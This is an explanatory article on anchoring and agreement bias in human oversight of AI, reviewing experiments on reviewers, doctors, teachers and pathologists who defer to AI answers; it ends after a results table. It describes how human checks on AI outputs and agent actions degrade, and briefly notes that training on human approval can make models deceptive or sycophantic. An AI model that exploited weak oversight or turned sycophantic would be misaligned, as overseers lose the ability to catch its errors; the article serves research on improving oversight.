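# Anchoring and agreement bias in human oversight of AI judgements, and procedures to reduce them

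## What are anchoring and agreement bias, and where do they enter human oversight of AI?

Anchoring occurs when the first value or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Agreement bias is a person's tendency to agree with an AI more often than the evidence warrants. Both matter in human oversight of AI, where people judge, approve or correct what AI systems produce, because the overseer usually sees the AI's answer, score or recommendation before forming their own view.

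Suppose a reviewer is checking the accuracy scores that an AI gives to summaries of medical articles. Her screen shows an article, its summary and the AI's score, 5 out of 10, and she has to decide whether the score is right. Without seeing the AI's score, she would have given the summary an 8. Having seen the 5, she may settle on a 6, or she may click "correct" and move on. Either way, the score is recorded as checked by a human, and readers of the file can't tell how much of the judgement was her own.

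### Anchoring

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop on 10 or 65, then asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among people who saw the 65, even though the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

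An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of students five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted the result upward, but not by enough.

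Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and moves away from it until the value seems plausible, which is too early, because adjusting takes effort. On this account, the reviewer starts at 5, feels that it is too low, and stops at 6, the first score she could defend.

The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, which the psychologists Strack and Mussweiler set out in 1997 in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*. Comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind information that fits the anchor, and that information is then easier to recall when the person makes an estimate. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking whether the mean annual temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C. People tend to test whether it is 20°C, so they think of warm days. Similarly, the reviewer who is asked whether 5 is right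 looks for faults that would justify it, such as a missing caveat or a muddled sentence, and then remembers those faults when she sets her own score.

Experiments give some support to each account. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard set-up, and others in which anchors worked even when people had been told to disregard them. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* cites earlier work suggesting that adjustment matters more for anchors people produce themselves, and selective accessibility more for anchors that someone else supplies, though both may contribute. An AI's score is a supplied anchor. Extra time should help a person who stopped adjusting too soon, but it may do less for someone who already has one-sided evidence in mind.

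Another explanation of anchoring is that people move towards a number because they assume that whoever supplied it meant it to be plausible. That assumption is mistaken when the number comes from a wheel of fortune, but it is often correct for an AI's score, and following a good adviser can be sensible.

The direction of the anchoring effect is well established, but its size is much less certain. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, an overview of the research, describes large replications across many laboratories that found clear anchoring effects. It also describes a study in which an anchor raised people's bids by 31%. When Li and colleagues replicated that study in 2025 with far more statistical power, they found a rise of about 3.4%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Expertise does not reliably protect people from anchoring. In another experiment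 in the overview, experienced German judges gave longer sentences after loaded dice landed on a high total, even though they believed the roll was random.

### Four biases in the reviewer's case

Under anchoring in the strict sense, the reviewer's score should land near 5, and it should have landed higher if the screen had shown a 9. The source of the number need not matter. Automation bias means treating a machine's output as correct and giving too little weight to evidence against it, so the pull should weaken if the same 5 appears beside a trainee's name. Automation bias also covers things the AI leaves out. For example, if the AI didn't flag a wrong dosage, the reviewer may never check the dosage.

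Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. It can lead a reviewer to reject the AI's judgement as well as to accept it. If she knows that the summary's writer is careful, she will defend her own score of 8 against the AI's 5. She will agree with the AI too readily if she already thought the summary was poor, or once she has adopted the 5 as her working view and starts looking for faults to justify it.

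Agreement bias means that, over many such scores, the reviewer clicks "correct" more often than she should, whatever the cause. Any of the other biases could produce this, and so could a wish to save effort if disagreeing means typing a new score and a reason. A single click can't show which cause is at work, so an experimenter has to change the number, the label on its source or the effort of disagreeing, and see which change affects the answers.

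Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put some of these distinctions into a formula for a choice between two options. For the reviewer, the options are that the AI's score is right or that it is wrong:

odds that the score is right = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A fully rational reviewer has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring means that β is above 1, so she gives the AI's output too much weight. Confirmation bias means that γ is above 1, so she gives her prior belief too much weight. Suppose her reading of the summary makes the score three times as likely to be wrong as right, the AI's record favours "right" by 2 to 1, and she had no prior leaning. The odds that the score is right are 1/3 × 2 × 1, or 2/3, so she should reject it. If β is 2, the same evidence gives odds of 1/3 × 2² × 1, or 4/3, and she accepts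 it.

The formula assumes that she takes in the evidence and the AI's output independently of each other. Selective accessibility violates that assumption because the AI's output changes which evidence she notices. Rastogi and colleagues represent this as a distortion of α.

A β above 1 would describe automation bias just as well as anchoring. The literature uses the terms loosely, so what a study measured is a better guide than the name it gives to the result. Rastogi and colleagues observe that other researchers have studied anchoring on AI output as a part of automation bias, and they measure anchoring by how often people agree with the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats automation bias as one cause of over-reliance, which it defines as the behaviour of accepting an output when it is wrong or delegating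 when one should not. "Agreement bias" has no settled meaning, and some papers use it for a bias in AI systems that verify the work of other AI systems.

### The official reading of automation bias

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, is the nearest thing to an official summary of the evidence. In the February edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. They find evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. They also report that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias.

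Bengio and colleagues' main illustration is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants. Each participant read ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure shown above each table was correct. The figures were labelled "according to the AI", but the researchers had written them. A randomly chosen half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others. Bengio and colleagues also report the finding that people who liked AI accepted more errors.

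In Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to type corrections made participants more likely to accept the AI's figures, whether right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in the regression analysis) because they also left more correct figures alone. Bengio and colleagues, citing other research, write that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but Beck and colleagues found no such effect. Participants whose first three AI figures were all wrong treated the next seven much like participants whose first three were all right. The link with attitudes is a correlation, based on the 1,230 participants who had also completed a survey about AI a week earlier.

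### Where human judgements enter oversight

AI oversight relies on human judgements at several points, and at each one, others later treat the person's agreement as a second, independent opinion. If the first opinion influenced the second, the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Anchoring and agreement bias can first enter during training, when people label data, often by correcting labels an AI has suggested, and rate or rank a model's answers so that further training can steer it towards what people approve of. Mistakes they miss go into the next model. Beck and colleagues add that project managers often judge labels by how far the labellers agree with one another, but labellers who all saw the same AI suggestion may agree because of it. Errors that start from an AI's suggestion also follow a pattern, whereas people who label from scratch tend to make scattered errors that partly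 cancel out. Bengio and colleagues also warn that pushing training on human approval too far can make models deceptive or sycophantic (inclined to move towards the view a user has expressed).

These biases also enter during evaluation, when a person marks a model's answers as right or wrong. If seeing an answer makes the person more likely to mark it right, the model's measured accuracy rises although the model has not improved. Developers and regulators who rely on the figure then believe the system is safer or more capable than it is.

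A doctor who confirms an AI-assisted diagnosis, or an auditor who clears an AI-assisted decision on an invoice, is meant to catch errors. How many they catch depends on the kind of error. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. In a batch with 10 errors, the higher rate would leave about 2 in place and the lower rate about 7, though both batches would be marked as checked by a human.

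The last point where these biases enter is the approval of an AI agent's actions. Agents take actions such as running commands or changing files, and many ask a person to approve a step before they carry it out. If the person merely goes along with the proposal, the approval no longer works as a safeguard, and the action takes effect straight away. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related case, in which a programmer accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite knowing enough to do otherwise.

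### How researchers measure the pull

Most experiments on advice use the judge-advisor design, in which a person answers, sees advice and then answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design with an AI as the advisor. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features it highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made another prediction and rated their confidence again.

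For binary answers, the usual measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up adopting the AI's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in the same way, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one. The measure excludes cases where the two agreed from the start, because those cases cannot show whether the AI influenced the person. If a reviewer judges 100 items, disagrees with the AI on 20 and changes to its answer on 12 of those, her switch rate is 12/20, or 60%. Her final agreement with the AI is 92%, but she already agreed with it on 80% of the items before she saw its answers.

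For numbers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

One measure of how much advice influences a person is the change in their estimate divided by the gap between their initial estimate and the advice. If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 80 and settles on 60, the measure is 20/40, or 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated a closely related quantity, the weight on the advice in a fitted model of the final forecasts. The weight was 0.65 for a company's AI, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert, so on this evidence, influence of that size is not unique to AI. Neither measure shows by itself whether people were wrong to move toward the advice. To determine that,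 researchers have to know when the advice was wrong, and separate over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) from under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

A limit of the judge-advisor design for oversight is that it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The reviewer with the 5 on her screen gave no initial answer, so nobody can calculate her switch rate or her weight of advice. If she agrees with the AI on 92 items out of 100, its answers may have swayed her on many of them or on none.

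The remedy is a control group of similar reviewers who judge the same items without seeing the AI's answers. If their judgements match the AI's on 80 items in 100, seeing the AI's answers accounts for the other 12 points. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes the same point formally for a judge who receives an algorithm's recommendations. Each judge has a default decision, the one they would make without the aid, and complies only when they follow a recommendation that differs from that default. Agreement is therefore always at least as frequent as compliance. The paper also models judges who respond more to recommendations the more often they see them. For these judges, the measured effect depends on how many of their cases come with a recommendation.

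Every participant in the study by Beck and colleagues saw an AI figure, so the study could only compare different ways of arranging the review. Participants missed more than two thirds of the errors that depended on the reporting rules. The AI's figure may have misled them, or the rules may have been hard to apply. To find out which, the study would have needed a group that read the same tables without the figure.

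## When is agreeing with an AI a bias rather than good sense?

To call agreement with an AI a bias, researchers need a standard for how much agreement the evidence warrants. A control group can show that the AI's answers changed people's decisions, but not that the change was a mistake, because advice that is usually right should change people's minds.

### When switching is the right choice

Suppose the reviewer now has a yes-or-no question: is this summary accurate? On her own, she is right 80% of the time. The AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so her chance of a mistake is the same whether or not the AI has made one. In 100 summaries, on average:

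- both are right on 72 (0.9 × 0.8)
- only the AI is right on 18 (0.9 × 0.2)
- only the reviewer is right on 8 (0.1 × 0.8)
- both are wrong on 2 (0.1 × 0.2)

They disagree on 26 summaries. The chance that the AI is right when they disagree is:

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69

If the reviewer knows nothing else about the case, she should switch to the AI's answer. Switching every time raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%, but she also gives up a correct answer on 8 summaries in 100. Anyone who checked those 8 afterwards would call her switches over-reliance.

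The 69% holds only if both accuracy figures apply to the kind of case she is judging. Suppose the AI is right on only 70% of summaries of statistical papers, while she is still right on 80%. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is then 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, so she should keep her answer. With two possible answers and no other information, she should switch only if the AI is more accurate than she is on that kind of case.

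The figure also changes if she has information that the AI lacks. Suppose she knows the research behind half of the summaries. She is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest, which still averages 80%, while the AI is right on 90% of each group. When they disagree, the AI has a 32% chance of being right about a familiar summary and an 83% chance about an unfamiliar one. If she keeps her own answers on the familiar summaries and takes the AI's on the others, she will be right 92.5% of the time, more often than either of them alone.

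The reviewer's and the AI's errors are often not independent. If both are wrong on 6 summaries in 100 instead of 2, they disagree on 18, and the AI is right on 14 of those, or 78%. When they agree, their shared answer is right 93% of the time instead of 97%, so a reviewer who assumes independence will trust agreement too much.

### What too much weight looks like

The formula from Rastogi and colleagues, with its exponents α, β and γ, gives the same 69% when every exponent is 1. When the two disagree, the reviewer's own evidence favours her answer by 4 to 1 and the AI's accuracy favours its answer by 9 to 1. With no prior leaning, the odds that the AI is right are:

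(1/4)^α × 9^β × 1^γ

With exponents of 1, the odds that the AI is right are 9/4, a probability of 69%. If she anchors on the AI's answer with β = 2, the odds rise to 81/4, or 95%. She is then much too sure that the AI is right, but she still correctly switches to its answer. She would switch at any β above 0.63, so we can't tell from her answer whether she is anchored.

On a familiar summary, her evidence favours her own answer by 19 to 1. A rational reviewer would keep that answer, since the odds for the AI's answer are only 9/19. Once β passes about 1.34, she switches to the AI's answer, which makes the anchoring visible. Rastogi and colleagues note that their measure, agreement with the AI, works only for tasks where the person has reason to choose a different answer.

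*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after an AI recommendation, defines automation bias differently, as giving the recommendation more weight than one's own information, and automation neglect as giving it less. On this definition, a person can show automation bias while giving the AI less weight than a rational person would. If the reviewer's exponent is 0.8 for the AI and 0.5 for her own evidence, both are too low, but she still overestimates the chance that the AI is right, putting it at 74% instead of 69%.

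### Two experiments on time to decide

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time helps people move away from a wrong AI answer. Participants predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as past failures, absences and the parents' education. In the first experiment, 47 people recruited online practised on 15 cases and saw the correct result and the AI's prediction after each answer. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure, although the AI's accuracy on the full test set was 66.5%.

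Participants then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants worked through four blocks in random order, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student depending on the block, and could not move on early.

Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted increase was about 1 percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). Participants disagreed with the AI about the other 28 students only about 10% of the time at every time limit, although by the researchers' figures it was wrong about a quarter of those students.

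This result fits the idea that people stop adjusting too early. However, people with more time may read the student's record better, and might have improved as much without an AI. The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The second experiment, with 479 participants, did include such a group. The researchers trained a weaker AI on seven of the ten facts, while participants saw all ten and again heard that the AI was 85% accurate. Each participant judged 40 students, and the AI had low confidence in its prediction for half of them. Some groups had more time to judge that half, and one group also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

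| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 (low) or 10 (high) | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, with confidence shown | 25 (low) or 10 (high) | 61.9% | 43.8% |

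The AI was 60% accurate, so no group did much better than the AI, and none did better than people alone. The last column shows how strongly the AI's answers influenced people. Given 25 seconds, participants gave the same wrong answer as the AI 38% of the time without the AI, and about 62% of the time with its answer on the screen.

Extra time alone did little in this experiment. People who had 25 seconds for the low-confidence cases did about as well on them as people who had 17.5 seconds. Accuracy rose clearly only when participants also saw the AI's confidence, and Rastogi and colleagues note that their design cannot separate the effect of that information from that of the extra time. Participants who had more time but no explanation for it also followed the AI less often on the high-confidence cases. The researchers suspect that the long pauses on low-confidence predictions had made the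 AI look worse than it was.

### Collins's objection

Collins (2025) argues in a critique on his blog, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, that these participants were following what they understood to be good advice. They had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and their practice had confirmed it. They could have avoided any loss on the cases where the AI was wrong only by ignoring it completely.

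A person who is right 62% of the time and disagrees with an independent AI that is right 85% of the time should expect the AI to be right in about 78% of disagreements. The results from the group without the AI imply that it was actually right in only about 47%. Participants who switched to the AI's answer made a sensible choice based on a false figure.

Collins also points out that the AI's correct answers helped people. Across the groups, whatever made people less likely to follow a wrong answer also made them less likely to follow a correct one, so overall accuracy hardly changed. He adds that disagreement rates don't show whether a person starts from the AI's answer and adjusts, or defers to it unless she sees a clear reason not to. He criticises the first experiment for having no preregistered analysis and a barely significant result.

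Given this objection, the experiments do not demonstrate a bias. Participants were shown that the AI's confidence was low, but "low" confidence in an AI that is supposedly 85% accurate could still mean that it is usually right. The experiments still show that the AI's wrong answers caused people to give up correct judgements. An organisation that relies on those people to catch errors loses the same protection whether they were irrational or misinformed.

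The remedy depends on why overseers agree with the AI. Rastogi and colleagues defend the false accuracy figure as realistic, because an AI can perform worse in use than it did in testing. If overseers agree too often because their figure is outdated, they need a current one for the kind of case they are judging. Training them to resist anchoring would not correct the figure.

Collins goes further and argues that people more often give AI advice too little weight than too much. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which some people could adjust an algorithm's forecasts. The adjustments barely changed accuracy in one group and reduced it in another.

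Evidence from professionals supports the same conclusion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists received AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The August 2026 version reports the same findings. A study therefore cannot safely assume that people agree with an AI too much, and it has to be able to detect too little agreement as well.

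### What a study needs in order to show bias

To show that people agree too much, a study has to include cases where agreeing is a mistake. One way is to use questions with known answers, some of which the AI gets wrong, together with a control group. The questions also have to be ones people can often answer correctly by themselves. Otherwise, they may accept the AI's errors because they don't know the right answers.

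Researchers can also measure the AI's influence by assigning its position at random. Half of the reviewers see a summary marked "accurate" and the other half see the same summary marked "inaccurate". If 70% of the first group call it accurate and 40% of the second do, the AI's position has moved the result by 30 percentage points. This method works even for questions with no agreed answer.

Even with random assignment, a study doesn't prove bias if participants had good reason to trust the AI. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a study can blame bias only if it gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, including how the researchers will score their answers and how the AI's output relates to the truth. They reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published from 2018 to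 2021. Of these, 39 claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. A study that falls short can still show that an AI changed people's decisions. Given Collins's objection, the same applies to the study by Rastogi and colleagues.

Over-reliance and under-reliance need to be measured separately. A judge-advisor experiment can do this because it records each person's first answer. The table shows the two separately for the reviewer, who knows the research behind half of her summaries and disagrees with the AI on 26 of every 100.

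| What she does when they disagree | Follows the AI when it is right (out of 18) | Follows the AI when it is wrong (out of 8) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Always follows the AI | 18 | 8 | 90% |
| Follows it 73% of the time, at random | 13.2 | 5.8 | 87.3% |
| Follows it only on unfamiliar summaries | 15.8 | 3.2 | 92.5% |

The reviewer who always keeps her own answer has no over-reliance, but she has the worst accuracy. Even the best strategy follows the AI on about 3 of the 8 cases where it is wrong, because the reviewer cannot tell in advance which cases those are. A reviewer with good judgement can therefore show some over-reliance by this measure, and only the part that a well-informed reviewer could have avoided is bias.

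The last two rows have the same 73% switch rate, but their accuracy differs by about 5 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides lost accuracy into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. A switch rate combines the two. The reviewer who switches at random has no reliance loss, so her whole shortfall is discrimination loss.

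The same paper reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed that.

### Deference as the baseline

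If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who always follows it is right 90% of the time without judging anything. A review procedure that raised a reviewer's accuracy from 80% unaided to 88% would look successful, but she would have been more accurate if she had accepted every AI answer.

Many human-AI combinations have done worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing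 the AI's input.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), but did better than either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46). One experiment in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review is weakest where the AI is better at the task than its overseer.

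Results varied widely around these averages, and most of the experiments used AI systems that are now old. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems more capable than their overseers, notes that the analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant. Most oversight decisions are choices between options, such as approving or rejecting.

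Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in their earlier analysis. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, as the second comparison requires, and the gap shrank to −0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. Still, the results give no sign that the problem has gone away with newer systems.

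An oversight procedure therefore has to do better than deferring to the AI on the same cases. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless the radiologists' errors in weighing the AI's predictions could be corrected, it would be best to send cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

Accuracy is the right score only if all errors are equally harmful. Suppose wrongly accepting the AI's answer does the reviewer's organisation three times as much harm as wrongly overruling it. Across the 26 disagreements, always following the AI produces 8 errors and 24 units of harm (8 × 3), while always keeping her own answer produces 18 errors and 18 units. Deference is then the worse policy, even though it gives more correct answers. Where a missed error could do serious harm, the comparison with deference has to take that harm into account.

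## How far does seeing an AI's answer shift a person's judgement?

An early experiment measured the shift by altering criminal risk scores. Online participants read short profiles of 40 real defendants, each with a score from COMPAS, software that many US state courts use to predict reoffending. They then gave each defendant a risk score of their own. The researchers had lowered the COMPAS scores by 3 points for one group and raised them by 3 for the other, within the limits of the scale. Participants who saw the lowered scores gave an average of 3.88, and those who saw the raised scores gave 5.96. A difference of up to 6 points in the scores shown therefore moved participants' own scores about 2 points apart.

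The real COMPAS scores did not make people more accurate. In a companion experiment with 225 participants, people predicted reoffending correctly 54.2% of the time without the scores and 51.0% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) also varied the AI's position, in a hiring task. Its 528 participants chose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. Without an AI, or with one that had no racial preference, people chose the groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases, so the preference came from the AI. Using the AI to break a tie between equal candidates doesn't lower the quality of any single hire, so a reviewer who checks choices one at a time may never see the harm, which appears only over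 many choices.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

To measure how much a wrong AI answer reduces people's accuracy, researchers need to know how accurate people are without it. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, a 2021 study, compared clinicians' choices of antidepressant with those of experts. The clinicians' average accuracy was 0.357 with no recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with an incorrect one. The drop with incorrect recommendations was statistically significant, but the gain with correct ones was not.

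Other experiments have found much larger losses. In a 2026 preprint co-authored by Capraro, access to wrong AI advice cut people's accuracy from 27.5% without advice to 9.2%, a drop of about two thirds. It also almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. That matters for oversight because a reviewer who admits she doesn't know can pass the case to someone else, whereas a wrong answer is recorded as a completed check. The participants found the questions hard even without advice, so they had little knowledge of their own to weigh against it.

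Doctors have also abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing advice that the researchers wrote and presented as an AI's. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. When the advice was right, correct diagnoses rose by 13.2 points in one set of cases and 16.5 in another.

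Because the researchers decided how often the advice was wrong, these results don't show whether a real AI would do more harm than good. Suppose that correct advice adds 15 points to the doctors' accuracy and wrong advice subtracts 24, however often the AI is wrong. An AI that is wrong on 10% of cases would then raise their accuracy by about 11 points (0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 24). An AI would lower their accuracy only if it were wrong on more than about 38% of cases.

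The mix of right and wrong answers probably does matter, however. People who see many wrong answers in a short experiment may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would if the AI failed only once in a hundred cases. An experiment with planted errors can therefore understate how often people miss a rare error, even though it exposes them to more errors than they would normally face.

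### Harsh and generous errors

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts correct an error less when they believe it came from an AI. The participants were 1,339 teachers in Greece with about 20 years' experience on average. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and gave the grade they thought it deserved. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had.

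The 5 was always 3 points away from the fair grade, which teachers could work out from a list next to the exercise that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. For half of the teachers, four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. For the other half, one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one.

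| Error in the grade | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap, is adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by about 14%. With or without the adjustment, the AI label changed the average grade by less than a third of a point on a 10-point scale.

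The label made no detectable difference for the generous grade. But the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for the harsh grade, so this half of the experiment alone doesn't show that teachers treated the two sources equally. In a combined analysis, the label's effect did depend on whether the grade was too generous or too harsh.

All the teachers saw the same 5 and only its stated source varied, so the experiment isolates the added effect of the AI label but can't show how much the 5 itself influenced them. On average, their final grades were more than a point from the fair grade under either label, even though the list showed which answers were correct. The 5 may have anchored them, or they may have disagreed with the researchers about what the work deserved.

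Teachers' views of the grader may partly explain why a harsh grade is harder to overrule when it comes from an AI. After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on qualities such as ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on the harsh grade and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. Teachers who had let the 5 stand may also have rated the grader more highly to justify their decision.

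The ratings don't fit this explanation neatly. On average, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, though the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. Strictness may have made the AI look more competent. An organisation that tests its overseers only on an AI's generous errors can't assume they will catch the harsh ones.

### Evidence that contradicts the AI

The teachers in that experiment each made one decision and never learned whether it was right. An overseer who works with a system for months sees how its judgements turn out, and should be able to discover if it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments.

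In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

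Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. On average, they rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' treatment choices helped to hide the error. At those rates, a physician would treat about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. She would see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, which would seem to confirm that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. But she would have left only about 3 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without treatment.

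Physicians who began by following the classification were acting reasonably, since they knew nothing else about the patients, but they drew the wrong conclusion after 60 results. Withholding the drug also lowered each untreated patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, which meant about 7 fewer recoveries among the 30 "less sensitive" patients in the experiment.

In the second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug had no effect. Vinas told DHInsights, a digital health publication, that patients recovered equally often with and without it.

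Neither experiment had a group that saw no classification, or one that saw the same classification from a human, so the results don't show that the AI label made the physicians slower to learn. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among lay people, using a classification not presented as an AI's. A false label from any source might have this effect, because people act on it and then learn from the results of their own actions.

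### A working AI and a countdown

Most of these experiments used invented AI answers, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used answers from a real system. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

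| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct answers lost to a wrong AI estimate | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 answers | 19.4 | 27.8 |

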